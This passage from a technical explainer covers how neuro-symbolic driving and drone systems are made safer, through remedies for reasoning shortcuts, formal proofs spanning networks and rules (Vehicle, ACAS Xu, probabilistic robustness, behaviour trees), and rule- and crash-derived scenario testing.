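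In the worst case, developers have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and may still misidentify concepts in the rest. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations. Large pretrained models can supply labels more cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues cite evidence that they get even some basic visual concepts wrong, so people would have to check a sample. A sensible compromise is to label the concepts that could lead to a death if the system confused them, and accept more doubt about the others.

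Training on extra tasks can replace some of the labels. In AddMul, learning sums and products together raised the concept scores of all three designs above 98. The developers still have to collect answers for the second task, and that task must separate the right concepts. In a similar small example, Marconato and colleagues show that asking for the sum and which digit is larger still allows a shortcut.

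Changing the rules needs no new labels. For example, a rule can forbid `red_light` and `green_light` together. The network can then no longer report a pedestrian crossing in front of a green light as a red light, as long as the training data include such scenes and the network recognises green lights. The rule doesn't prevent the opposite error of reporting a red light as a pedestrian. Developers also can't always find a rule to add. If the task is to read digits and add them, for example, the rules of addition are fixed. Marconato and colleagues list no benchmark results for this remedy in their overview.

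Prototypes let a network learn concepts from a few labelled examples. The network maps each image to a point in an abstract space and assigns it the concept whose labelled examples are nearest. With one labelled image for each concept, Andolfi and Giunchiglia raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4 to 96 on EvenOdd and from 25 to 94 on Kand-Logic. The Kand-Logic score fell to 65 when one concept had no labelled example and to 42 when two had none.

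On BDD-OIA, with 126 images labelled for all 21 concepts, the score rose only from 8 to 16. The variation between runs was about as large as the scores themselves, so even that gain is uncertain. Collapse fell more clearly, from 0.82 to 0.35. The method depends on images of the same concept ending up close together, which is much easier with handwritten digits than with street scenes.

A separated architecture removed every shortcut in the experiments with complete data, but not in EvenOdd, where combinations were missing. It also needs an input that comes in parts. The two digits are already separate, but a street scene needs another detector to cut out the people and the lights, and that detector makes its own mistakes. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) instead changed how the network connects to the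 rules, tying each network output to exactly one logical fact. This significantly reduced shortcuts, again on variants of the digit tasks.

Developers can also add training penalties that need no labels. One requires the network to keep enough information to reconstruct the image, which discourages merging but not swapping. On EvenOdd, none of the penalties tested in the 2023 study was enough by itself. A penalty that spreads the network's answers over more concepts, combined with labels for some of the digits, worked well for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks but not for Semantic Loss.

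If shortcuts remain after all this, an ensemble can reveal where they are. A method called bears trains several extractors, usually five to ten, and rewards them for finding different maps that all give the right actions. If one member calls a lone pedestrian a red light and another does not, their average is uncertain about both concepts but confident about those on which all members agree. Marconato and colleagues add that developers can then focus their labelling on the uncertain concepts. The method requires training and running several networks, and it does not remove the shortcuts.

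A single ordinary network can't easily represent this kind of uncertainty, because most designs treat the concepts as independent. Suppose one of `pedestrian` and `red_light` is true, but the network can't determine which. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, the formula assigns a probability of 0.25 to neither being true, so the probability of stopping is only 75%. Training on the correct action then pushes the network towards a confident answer, whether right or wrong. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this with a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so that later choices can depend on earlier ones. In experiments it matched or improved on bears.

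The rules also have to take the ensemble's uncertainty into account. If three of five members correctly detect a lone pedestrian and two detect a red light instead, the average scores are 0.6 and 0.4. The car's interface contract would accept the concept scored 0.6 as true and discard the disagreement, so the engineers would need to add a clause that returns `unknown` whenever the members disagree about a concept.

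## Proving safety properties across neural and symbolic parts

Tests on labelled images can show that a network usually reports the right concepts, but they cover only the photographed scenes, whereas a proof covers every input in a stated set, including untested ones. Hybrid systems are hard to prove safe because their safety usually depends on both the network and the rules, and the tools that verify networks can't verify ordinary programs, and vice versa.

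### Three proofs instead of one

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) splits the proof into three smaller ones. In its setting, a program calls a neural network for one calculation that nobody knows how to write by hand. The program works in interpretable quantities, such as metres, while the network takes and returns plain numbers, usually scaled to a small range. An embedding function *e* converts the program's quantities into the network's numbers, and an unembedding function *u* converts the network's output back into the program's quantities. If *f* is the trained network and *s* is the program around it, the whole system is *s*(*u* ∘ *f* ∘ *e*), where ∘ means that the functions run in sequence from right to left.

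The engineers choose two intermediate properties. Property A states, in the program's units, what the calculation must achieve. Property B makes a matching demand on the network's raw numbers. They then need:

1. a program proof, that the program is safe with any calculation that has property A;
2. a translation proof, that any network with property B also has property A once *e* and *u* are attached;
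3. a network proof, that the trained network has property B.

Together, the network proof and the program proof show that the system is safe. The program proof doesn't depend on any particular network, so engineers can complete it before training starts. If they later retrain the network, they only have to repeat the network proof.

### A car in a crosswind

In one example, a car drives on a straight road 6 units wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of up to 0.25, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 in each time step. At every step, a network receives the current and previous sensor readings and outputs a change in the car's sideways speed. The car must never leave the road, which means staying within 3 units of the centre line.

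Daggitt and colleagues describe this world in Agda, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof that a person writes. Each time step follows four equations:

new wind = wind + wind shift
new position = position + speed + new wind
new reading = new position + sensor error
new speed = speed + network(new reading, old reading)

Property A applies whenever the current reading *x* and the previous reading *y* are both between −3.25 and 3.25. It requires that

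|network(*x*, *y*) + 2*x* − *y*| < 1.25.

The figure 1.25 comes from the equations. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be three successive positions. The car's next movement equals its last one, *p*₁ − *p*₀, plus the network's correction *c* and the new wind shift *w*, so

*p*₂ = 2*p*₁ − *p*₀ + *c* + *w*.

The network receives the readings *x* and *y* instead of the true positions. If the sensor errors are ε₁ and ε₀, then *p*₁ = *x* − ε₁ and *p*₀ = *y* − ε₀, which gives

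*p*₂ = (*c* + 2*x* − *y*) − 2ε₁ + ε₀ + *w*.

Property A keeps the bracket below 1.25 in size. The sensor errors add at most 0.5 and 0.25, and the wind adds at most 1. The total is less than 3, so the car is still on the road. Its next reading is therefore within 3.25, and property A applies again. The same argument works at every later step, so the car stays on the road for a drive of any length, provided it starts safely, for example in the middle of the road with no wind and no sideways speed.

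The bracket is exactly zero when *c* = *y* − 2*x*, and the network's output may differ from this value by up to 1.25. For example, if a reading of 2.0 is followed by one of 2.5, the output must be between −4.25 and −1.75.

The proof has no margin. If the sensor error could reach 0.3, the worst case would be 1.25 + 0.9 + 1 = 3.15, and the proof would fail. The engineers would then need a network that stays within 1.1, rather than 1.25, for readings of up to 3.3.

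### The embedding gap

The network never receives *x* itself. The embedding function converts readings from the range −4 to 4 into the range 0 to 1 by adding 4 and dividing by 8. If *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the converted readings, then *x* = 8*x*₀ − 4 and *y* = 8*x*₁ − 4, and property A becomes property B:

2.75 < 16*x*₀ − 8*x*₁ + *c* < 5.25, for *x*₀ and *x*₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625.

A road expert would not recognise this as a safety requirement. The conversion here takes one line of code, but a real embedding function may be any length and produce tens of thousands of numbers.

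Daggitt and colleagues use the term embedding gap for the lack of a practical way to do the translation proof. Proof assistants are good at reasoning about programs, but a person would have to write out property B by hand and then reason about it. Automatic solvers for networks can handle property B, but not discrete data or arbitrary code in *e* and *u*. Engineers therefore tend to write the requirement three times, once each for the training software, the solver and the proof assistant, and judge informally that the versions agree.

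A small mistake can make such a proof worthless. Suppose an engineer gives the solver the right input range but forgets to convert the inequality, and asks it to prove that |*c* + 2*x*₀ − *x*₁| < 1.25. A network that ignores the sensor and always outputs −0.5 satisfies this, because the expression then stays between −1.219 and 1.219. If the car started in the middle of the road on a windless day, that network would steer it to the edge in four steps and off the road in the fifth.

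With the Vehicle tool, engineers write the requirement once, in the program's units, together with the embedding function. Daggitt and colleagues built a compiler that turns this text into three outputs, including a training penalty that measures how far the network is from meeting the requirement and a set of queries for Marabou, a solver specialised in neural networks. The car example produces two queries, one for each side of the inequality, which Marabou uses to search for a violation. If Marabou finds none, the network has property B. If it finds one, Vehicle converts it back into sensor readings that an engineer can interpret.

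The compiler also writes a statement of property A for Agda, where the engineers combine it with the program proof. Agda couldn't hold a large network, so it relies on Vehicle's record of the solver's result, which includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the network file. If someone retrains the network and replaces the file, Agda rejects the proof until the solver has run again. This helps with change control because nobody can attach an old proof to a new network by accident.

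Daggitt and colleagues proved that the training penalty and the solver queries express the same requirement, but they haven't yet proved the export to Agda correct. Agda also has to accept the solver's answer without checking it until machine-checkable certificates are available. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so a requirement that multiplies two unknown quantities produces an error message. Training with the penalty makes the network more likely to pass verification but doesn't guarantee it.

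Vehicle's developers call the car a toy scenario, but their proof is complete, running from a network's weights to a property of the program around it. They believe it is the first modular proof to use both kinds of prover. The larger obstacle to using the method on the one-rule car is that somebody has to write property A. They acknowledge that Vehicle is hard to apply to computer vision, where no one can state precisely what a correct output is.

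### From ACAS Xu to millions of neurons

The network proof has the longest history of the three. Its standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises remote pilots of unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification* (Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025) describes its structure. Engineers replaced a large lookup table with 45 small networks. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. It takes five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

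In 2017, Katz and others evaluated these networks with Reluplex, a solver that prompted much of the later work. Each neuron replaces a negative sum with zero. Once a solver has fixed whether each neuron's sum is negative, the network is a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve. With 300 neurons there are up to 2^300 combinations of cases, so a solver is useful only if it can rule out most of them without trying each one.

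Solvers have improved greatly since then. Daggitt and colleagues report that specialised tools can now verify properties of networks with up to millions of neurons, while the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant has a few hundred. ACAS Xu is still used as a benchmark, for example in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). ACAS Xu suits proof because its inputs have physical meanings, so an engineer can write "the other aircraft is 5,000 feet away" as a condition on one number.

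### Rules that work with probabilities

The car at dusk reached opposite decisions depending on whether its software rounded the scores to true and false or combined them as probabilities. Verifying systems that combine probabilities requires a method that can track uncertainty through the rules. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. In its driving example, one network detects a red light and a car in front, and another chooses whether to brake or accelerate. The rules require the vehicle to brake for either hazard and to take exactly one of the two actions. The system calculates the probability *p* that the networks' outputs satisfy the rules.

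To make this calculation fast, software first compiles the rules into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions, subtractions and multiplications. These rules give

*p* = brake + accelerate × (1 − car in front) × (1 − red light).

The vehicle obeys the rules if it brakes, or if it accelerates with no hazard ahead. If the scores are 0.7 for brake, 0.3 for accelerate, 0.8 for a car in front and 0.6 for a red light, then the probability that the vehicle obeys the rules is *p* = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.724.

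Since the circuit uses only simple arithmetic, Manginas and colleagues can attach it to the end of the networks and run an existing network verifier on the combination. For a given image, the verifier calculates bounds on *p* when every pixel can change by up to a small amount ε. The system counts as robust for that image if *p* stays above 0.5 for all such changes.

Suppose that, for one image, the score for braking can range from 0.6 to 0.8, the score for a car in front from 0.7 to 0.9, and the score for a red light from 0.5 to 0.7. The score for accelerating is always 1 minus the score for braking. If only one score changes, *p* changes in a straight line, so its extremes must occur where every score is at one end of its range. Three scores have eight such combinations, and checking them gives

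lowest: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.612
highest: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.830.

Interval arithmetic is quicker and bounds each part of the formula separately. The accelerating score ranges from 0.2 to 0.4, so the product ranges from 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006 to 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.060. Adding the range for braking gives 0.606 to 0.860. The upper figure combines a braking score of 0.8 with an accelerating score of 0.4, which can't occur together because the two scores must add to 1. The interval is therefore too wide, but it always contains the exact range. Both methods give a lower bound above 0.5, so both prove this image robust.

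Closer to the threshold, interval arithmetic can fail to prove that a robust system is robust. For example, if braking ranged from 0.44 to 0.74, with at most 0.7 for a car in front and 0.5 for a red light, the exact lower bound would be 0.524, enough to show robustness, but the interval bound would be only 0.479, which is too low.

The exact method becomes impractical as the rules grow, because each extra score doubles the number of combinations. Manginas and colleagues show that a yes-or-no version of the exact problem is NP^PP-complete. Roughly, this means a solver has to search for a good combination, and checking even one candidate involves a hard counting problem. Compiling the rules beforehand handles the counting, but the solver still has to search the combinations.

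#### Digits and dashcam images

Manginas and colleagues first tested the method on sums of handwritten digits. They trained a network that recognises single digits with 98% accuracy. Adding more digits to the sum let them make the rules larger. The table compares using interval arithmetic for both the network and the rules with a version that calculates exact bounds for the rules. Each pixel could change by up to 0.001.

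| Digits in the sum | Proved robust with intervals only | Proved robust with exact bounds for the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

Using the quick method for the rules loses very little. Most of the decline from two digits to five would be expected if the verifier could prove about 95% of single digits robust, since 0.95 to the power 5 is 0.77. When the pixels could change by 0.01, the exact version did not finish a single five-digit sum in 72 hours, although it could use up to 1,024 processor threads and the interval version used one. Marabou took an average of 314 seconds per image to verify the digit network without any rules.

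The driving test used 3,143 colour frames of 240 by 320 pixels from 22 dashcam videos. The researchers kept only frames in which the vehicle was obeying the rules. The two six-layer networks had accuracies of 97.2% for the hazards and 96.3% for the action.

| Largest change to each pixel value | Test images proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
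| 0.001 | 0.00% |

Each image took less than a tenth of a second, so the method is fast enough for networks and images of this size. However, it can only handle changes far smaller than those caused by low sun or a dirty lens. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels for each colour, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one level is about 0.004. The method proved nothing about changes a quarter of that size.

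An image that fails the test may still be robust, because the intervals get looser with every layer of the network. Manginas and colleagues suggest using tighter bounds and training networks to be easier to verify.

The threshold also needs justification. A lower bound of 0.606 is enough to pass a robustness test, but it would be hard to defend as a safety target, because the system's own scores could still imply a nearly 40% chance that it is breaking the rules.

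### Describing a stop sign with a second network

No one can write a formula over pixels that covers all stop signs. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by letting another network supply the missing definition. If *f* is the driving network and *g* is a network that detects stop signs, the requirement becomes

if *g*(image) = "yes", then *f*(image) = "decelerate".

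The network *g* is called a specification network. A solver can treat *f* and *g* as one set of equations and search for an image for which *g* outputs "stop sign" and *f* outputs anything other than "decelerate". If no such image exists, the requirement holds for every possible image.

Xie and colleagues advise training the specification network on different data from the driving network, and preferably giving it a different design, to avoid shared errors. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could publish reference networks. That would give applicants a common standard, although a manufacturer might then train its own network to agree with the reference, including its mistakes.

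Xie and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, using very small networks. The largest had three hidden layers of 35 neurons, and the traffic-sign images were only 16 by 16 pixels. One requirement was that if the specification network recognised a certain sign or digit, the other network give the same answer. Every traffic-sign network passed. For digits, the solver found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time. They believe the low resolution of the traffic-sign images explains the difference, and note that they had not trained any of the networks to meet the requirements.

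The failures are less alarming than they seem, because a search through every possible image includes random noise that no camera would record. The researchers also trained a specification network to reproduce realistic images and limited the search to images that it could reproduce well. The counterexamples then looked like digits instead of the noise that an ordinary search found, so developers can learn much more from them.

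A proof of this kind shows that two networks agree. If both miss a stop sign behind a branch, the "if" part of the requirement is false for that image and the proof still holds. A specification network that never reports a stop sign would make the requirement true for any driving network. Anyone relying on such a proof should therefore first test the specification network on labelled images, as thoroughly as the network it checks.

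### Networks inside behaviour trees

A behaviour tree is a common way to program robots. Software runs through the tree from the root at regular intervals, called ticks. Some nodes try their branches in order until one succeeds, and others run them in order until one fails. The leaves check conditions or carry out actions. In a neuro-symbolic behaviour tree, at least one leaf uses a neural network.

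*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) translates such trees for nuXmv, a model checker, which explores every state that a system can reach and either confirms a property or gives a sequence of events that violates it. For a network with a few whole-number inputs, BehaVerify runs the network on every possible input and stores the outputs in a table. The model checker then uses this table, which describes the network exactly.

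Their example is a drone that flies between goals on a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles in 22 squares. A network with 1,000 neurons takes four numbers, which give the positions of the drone and the goal, and chooses a direction or no move. There are 10,000 possible inputs. The researchers trained two versions, one with 100% accuracy on its training data and one with 99.95%, and checked two properties of each.

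| Property | 100% accurate | 99.95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| The drone never enters an obstacle | Proved | Proved |
| The drone always eventually reaches its goal, unless the goal is inside an obstacle | Proved | Violated |

In the violation, the less accurate network kept choosing an action that brought the drone no closer to its goal, so the drone stopped permanently. One wrong decision out of 2,000 was enough to cause this, because the drone stayed in the same place and received the same input again. The network would get an almost perfect score on a test that evaluates each decision separately. The failure appears only when the verifier analyzes the drone, the network and the grid together over many ticks.

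Small changes in the wording of a requirement can hide a failure. Serbinowska and colleagues describe a drone that moves at random. The model checker refutes the claim that the drone always eventually reaches its goal, since it might fly back and forth forever, but confirms that it can always still reach the goal. An engineer who wrote the second claim but meant the first would get a valid proof of the wrong requirement.

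The table's size depends on the number of inputs, not the number of neurons. In 2025, Serbinowska and colleagues compared tables with a method that calculated the network's output inside the model checker. For a network of 300 neurons, verifying that the drone avoided obstacles took 153 seconds with that method and 0.07 seconds with the table. With a grid that produced 6.25 million inputs, they proved the same property in under 30 seconds, but after an hour they gave up on proving that the drone reached its goals.

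Tables can't cover camera images, because there are far too many possible images, but they suit networks that come after perception and receive a few discrete facts. This gives designers a reason to pass a short list of concepts to any network that makes decisions, as long as they have other evidence that those concepts are right.

### Following a system through time

Reachability analysis works with sets of states because cars and aircraft move through continuous space, where a verifier can't list every state. It starts with every state the system might be in, bounds everything the network could output for those states, and uses a model of the vehicle's motion to calculate where it could be a moment later. The verifier repeats this for each time step. If none of the resulting sets contains a collision, the system is safe for the period analyzed.

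The drone monitor RusTReach makes a similar calculation in flight, but it evaluates the network only at the centre of each set. A proof has to account for every point in the set, which takes more computation and makes the sets grow.

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 13 to 14 metres per second. A network sets the braking at 6 metres per second squared for the lower speed and 7.5 for the higher one, and interpolates linearly between them. After a tenth of a second, the slower car has slowed to 12.4 metres per second and the faster one to 13.25, a spread of 0.85. A verifier that stores speed and braking as two separate ranges must also allow the slow car to brake hard and the fast car to brake gently, so it calculates a range of 12.25 to 13.4, a spread of 1.15. After many steps, the calculated set may reach the obstacle even though no real car would.

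Star sets reduce this problem. They describe a set as a central point plus weighted combinations of several directions, which lets the verifier keep track of how faster cars brake harder. Zheng and colleagues cite the use of star sets to verify an emergency braking system controlled by a network trained with reinforcement learning. Researchers have verified many other neural controllers in ARCH-COMP, an annual competition that has a category for them. According to Zheng and colleagues, such methods now work for networks of the size that control and perception tasks need. Daggitt and colleagues say the results are difficult to pass to proof assistants, so engineers can't easily combine them with a larger program proof.

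Symbolic rules also complicate reachability analysis. If a rule triggers braking below 17 metres and the reachable set contains distances from 16 to 18, the verifier has to follow both the braking and non-braking cases. In the worst case, splitting this way at each of 20 steps produces more than a million branches. Rules that divide the state space into a few large regions are therefore easier to verify than rules with many thresholds.

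Serbinowska and colleagues tried to verify a simplified ACAS Xu over time, using tables in place of continuous sets. They assumed that both aircraft fly at the same altitude, which left five of the 45 networks, and checked that the aircraft stay at least 200 feet apart. To make this feasible, they rounded positions heavily and ran the system only once every six seconds. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 500 and 700 feet per second together cover 7,200 feet in that time, so they could pass through each other between checks. The researchers state that the model cannot support any argument that ACAS Xu is correct.

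The methods have handled networks of very different sizes, and the larger figures mostly come with simpler properties or smaller sets of inputs.

| Method | Networks handled | Extent of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant alone (Daggitt and colleagues) | A few hundred neurons | Properties of the network alone |
| Specialised solvers (Daggitt and colleagues) | Up to millions of neurons | Properties of the network alone |
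| Specification networks (Xie and colleagues) | Up to 105 hidden neurons in each of two networks | All images of up to 784 pixels |
| Arithmetic circuits (Manginas and colleagues) | Two six-layer networks with 230,400 input values | Tiny changes to individual images |
| Behaviour trees with tables (Serbinowska and colleagues) | 1,000 neurons | 10,000 inputs, over unlimited time |
| Simplified ACAS Xu (Serbinowska and colleagues) | Five networks of 300 neurons | A heavily rounded model, over time |

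### What a proof leaves open

A proof holds only for the inputs it covers. The driving experiment covered small neighbourhoods around roughly 630 test images, so it gives no guarantee about the next image a camera takes. The crosswind proof is much stronger because it covers every pair of readings in its range, but it still depends on the sensor error being at most 0.25. If engineers obtain that limit by conformal prediction and it fails once in 1,000 steps, the union bound gives no guarantee for a drive of 1,000 steps, even though the logic proved in Agda still holds.

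The model of the world may also be wrong. In the crosswind example, when a reading of 0 is followed by one of 2, the network must change the sideways speed by between 2.75 and 5.25 units. The equations apply this change at once, but real tyres need time and grip to produce it. On ice, the car could leave the road without contradicting the proof, because the proof applies only to a car that always follows its controller's commands. Engineers can compare the model with recorded drives, but this comparison is a test and covers only the recorded conditions.

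Even with a good model, verification can miss a fault if nobody wrote down the requirement it violates. Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt a drone's behaviour tree, which contained no neural network and which another team had published and checked. They added the requirement that the drone must land when its battery is critical, and the model checker found a violation. If the battery first ran low and then became critical, the tree could keep responding to the low battery and never start the landing. The earlier team had missed this fault because its specification did not include the battery.

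Rounding adds a smaller uncertainty. Verifiers usually treat a network's values as exact real numbers, but the computer in a vehicle rounds them to fit in 4 to 32 bits. Daggitt and colleagues warn that this mismatch can make a verifier's result wrong, and describe the problem as unsolved. Since the crosswind proof has no margin, a careful engineer would prove a bound of 1.2 instead of 1.25 and leave the difference for rounding errors.

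None of these methods establishes that a concept is grounded correctly. Swapping `car in front` and `red light` in the formula for *p* does not change its value, so a network that has learned a reasoning shortcut and confuses the two gets the same bounds as a correct one. Missing a hazard can even raise *p*. If the vehicle approaches a red light and the networks give probabilities of 0.05 for a red light, 0.05 for a car in front and 0.9 for accelerating, then *p* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.91. The verifier could then prove that the system robustly obeys its rules for this image, even though the vehicle is about to run the light.

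## Testing the complete system

A verifier that uses only a network's own scores can confirm that a car obeys its rules while the car runs a red light. A system test can catch this error because the tester knows what is in the scene and compares the car's behaviour with it. Zheng and colleagues call this conformance testing, or checking the whole system's behaviour against explicit requirements rather than measuring the accuracy of one model. They point out that some failures come from a series of decisions that each look plausible, which tests of single components would miss.

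Testers first derive test conditions from the rules and the known hazards, then turn these conditions into scenarios. Software checks whether each outcome is correct. Testers then determine which situations the tests have covered and identify the component that caused each failure.

### Conditions and outcomes

The car's rule gives four basic conditions, one for each combination of `pedestrian` and `red_light`. The hazard analysis adds circumstances in which the car is likely to make mistakes. If it lists three kinds of lighting (daylight, dusk and low sun) and pedestrians who are either in plain view or half hidden by a van, there are six kinds of scene for each kind of lighting, two without a pedestrian and four with one. That makes 18 in total.

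Each condition needs an expected outcome that a program, called a test oracle, can check. For a pedestrian at a green light, the oracle might require the car to stay at least one metre from the person and to drive on within ten seconds once the road is clear. Without the time limit, a car that never moved would pass. The oracle must also take its facts from the simulator, because if it used the car's own `pedestrian` concept, a car that failed to detect the person would pass too.

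### Scenarios from traffic rules

*TARGET* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) automates much of the work of turning traffic rules into test scenarios, using a language model to rewrite the rules in a small formal language. It generated 284 scenarios from 54 rules. Seven driving systems run in these scenarios produced 610 rule violations, collisions and timeouts. One fault can cause many such events, so the number of separate faults is probably much smaller. Developers of the tested systems confirmed two of the issues.

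An earlier version, *TARGET* (2023), describes the method in more detail. Each rule becomes a short description of the weather, the road, the signs, the vehicles and the behaviour the law requires, such as "yield" or "keep lane". A program searches the simulator's map for a route that matches the description, puts the tested car on it, and looks for a nearby route for the other road user. After the run, the oracle uses the recorded positions to check whether the car behaved as required, collided, or failed to arrive within 60 seconds.

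The researchers started with 98 rules from the Texas Driver Handbook. GPT-4 alone described 71 of them without error, and 90 when software also checked and corrected its output. A typical error was confusing what a driver is doing with what the driver ought to do. The simulator, CARLA, could represent only 54 of the 98 rules, even after the researchers added traffic signs and railway tracks. The other 44 therefore went untested, regardless of their importance.

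Four driving systems ran in the 217 scenarios of this version:

| System | Collisions | Rule violations | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAV | 2 | 69 | 70 |
| Auto | 14 | 104 | 45 |
| MMFN | 70 | 119 | 23 |
| Autoware | 112 | 95 | 27 |

LAV looks safest by collision count alone, but it often stopped at empty junctions and did not arrive in time.

### Scenarios from crashes

Test scenarios can come from crash reports as well as traffic rules. *SAFE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 reports from a US government crash database, each with a written summary and a sketch. GPT-4o converts each report into a formal description of the road layout, vehicles and surroundings, and is then queried again to check the description against the report. A program then builds the scene in a simulator and has the driving system under test control each vehicle in turn.

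The 50 reports produced 521 scenarios, and the driving systems crashed or broke rules in 159 of them (31%). Two systems in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator, failed in 14% and 20% of their scenarios, while the automatic driver in BeamNG, a more detailed simulator, failed in 91%. That high rate may reflect the driver's weakness more than the quality of the scenarios.

Luo and colleagues checked the extraction against descriptions that two experts had written for a quarter of the reports. The road layout was fully correct in 93.8% of cases, the surroundings in 100% and the vehicles in 80%. In one case the model reversed a car's direction, apparently because the sketch was low-resolution.

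In MetaDrive, SAFE reproduced about 15 of the 50 crashes, while an earlier tool reproduced three. In one failed attempt, both vehicles made the right movements but reached the junction at different times. Such failures are to be expected because the formal description includes directions and speed limits but not distances. Reproducing crashes is also an odd measure of success, because a good driving system should avoid some of the crashes that human drivers had.

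The language lacks the words to describe the one-rule car's accident. It has terms for five types of vehicle but none for pedestrians or traffic lights, and the time of day can only be "daytime" or "nighttime", so it can't specify dusk.

In both tools, a language model writes a restricted description that software can check, and ordinary programs produce the simulator code. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) takes the same approach to crash reports, noting that models asked to write simulator scripts directly often produce syntax errors or inconsistent scenes. The generated scenarios can also be starting points for fuzzing, in which a program repeatedly alters a test to find new failures. In *Multi Modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing*, scenarios built from text and images exposed 37 bugs directly and helped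 two fuzzers find 33% to 124% more.

### Measuring what the tests have reached

A large set of test scenarios may cover only a few situations. For neural networks, a common measure of variety is neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set value in at least one test. It was meant to serve the same purpose as code coverage in ordinary software, but a neuron, unlike a line of code, can't be traced to a requirement. Photographs of empty roads in different light might activate almost every neuron without ever showing a pedestrian. Two dusk images that differ only by a distant person might activate nearly the same neurons, although the car should drive on in one and stop in the other. Zheng and colleagues cite 2020 work by Harel-Canada and others, which found that higher neuron coverage does not necessarily reveal more faults.

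Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring coverage in the vocabulary of the rules instead: which objects, relations and changes the tests have included, which hazards they have triggered, and how close they have come to the limits in the interface contracts. For the one-rule car with `unknown` as a third value, a complete test set must reach nine combinations of reported concepts:

| | `red_light` false | `red_light` unknown | `red_light` true |
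|---|---|---|---|
| `pedestrian` false | go | slow | stop |
| `pedestrian` unknown | slow | slow | stop |
| `pedestrian` true | stop | stop | stop |

It must also reach the changes between situations, since a car can handle every still scene correctly and fail when one turns into another. The four combinations of true facts have 12 possible changes:

| Before | To neither | To red light only | To pedestrian only | To both |
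|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | brake | brake | brake |
| Red light only | move off | – | stay stopped | stay stopped |
| Pedestrian only | move off | stay stopped | – | stay stopped |
| Both | move off | stay stopped | stay stopped | – |

The change from "both" to "pedestrian only" happens when the light turns green while somebody is still crossing. Testers can easily overlook this change, and a system that handles it wrongly is dangerous. The nine reported combinations allow 72 possible changes, 46 of which alter the required action. Testers who can't cover all 72 should start with those 46.

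Testers should record coverage of both the true facts and the concepts that the network reports. The merged network, for example, reports every pedestrian as a red light. If a test set included hundreds of pedestrians, the record of true facts would look complete, but the record of reported concepts would have no entry with `pedestrian` true.

Larger rule sets have too many combinations of concepts to test them all, but testers can instead cover every combination of values for each pair of concepts. Thirty yes-or-no concepts form 435 pairs, each with four combinations of values, for a total of 1,740 cases. Each test covers one case from every pair, so eight carefully chosen tests can include all of them. More tests are needed if some combinations are physically impossible, and tests chosen this way may miss a fault that depends on three concepts together.

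Even small rules benefit from such tests. *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone controlled by logical rules. One of its illustrative rules defines a location as unsafe with two conditions, `on_fire` and `no_fly_zone`, joined by a comma. The comma means "and" in s(CASP), so the rule, read literally, does not classify a burning building outside a no-fly zone as unsafe. A test with only one condition true would reveal this immediately, and developers could then check whether it was intended.

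### Finding the component at fault

When a test fails, the symbolic interface helps testers narrow down the cause. They rerun the scenario, but feed the rules the true concepts from the simulator instead of the network's output. If the car now behaves correctly, the fault lies in the network or in the conversion of its scores into concepts. If the car still fails, the rules, the planner or the controls contain at least one fault, but the network may be faulty too. To find out, testers compare the concepts recorded in the original run with the true ones.

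A failure that persists with true concepts may also come from a missing concept, such as the cyclist that the car's rule doesn't mention.

The TARGET results contain a rough version of this experiment. Auto receives the true positions of other road users from the simulator, while the other three systems perceive the scene with neural networks. Auto's 104 rule violations therefore can't come from failures to detect other vehicles, so developers would have to look for the causes in its decision logic. Auto had only 14 collisions, which the researchers attribute to its perfect perception. Autoware had 112, and they suspect it has difficulty detecting stationary or slow vehicles. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the systems also plan differently. A proper test would run the same planner twice, once with positions from the simulator and once with neural perception.

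Kimbrell and colleagues' drone completed all five of its simulated tasks: inspecting an object, looking for debris, finding vehicles in a forbidden zone, spraying garden beds and delivering a package. It correctly refused to spray a bed that was blocked by rubble. A program translated the state of the simulation into logical facts, so no neural network had to recognise the rubble. Kimbrell and colleagues describe the drone's decisions as "guaranteed to be correct", but this can be true only if the facts and rules are correct. The experiment is good evidence that the rules can carry out a mission, but it did not test how well the drone would perform using a camera.

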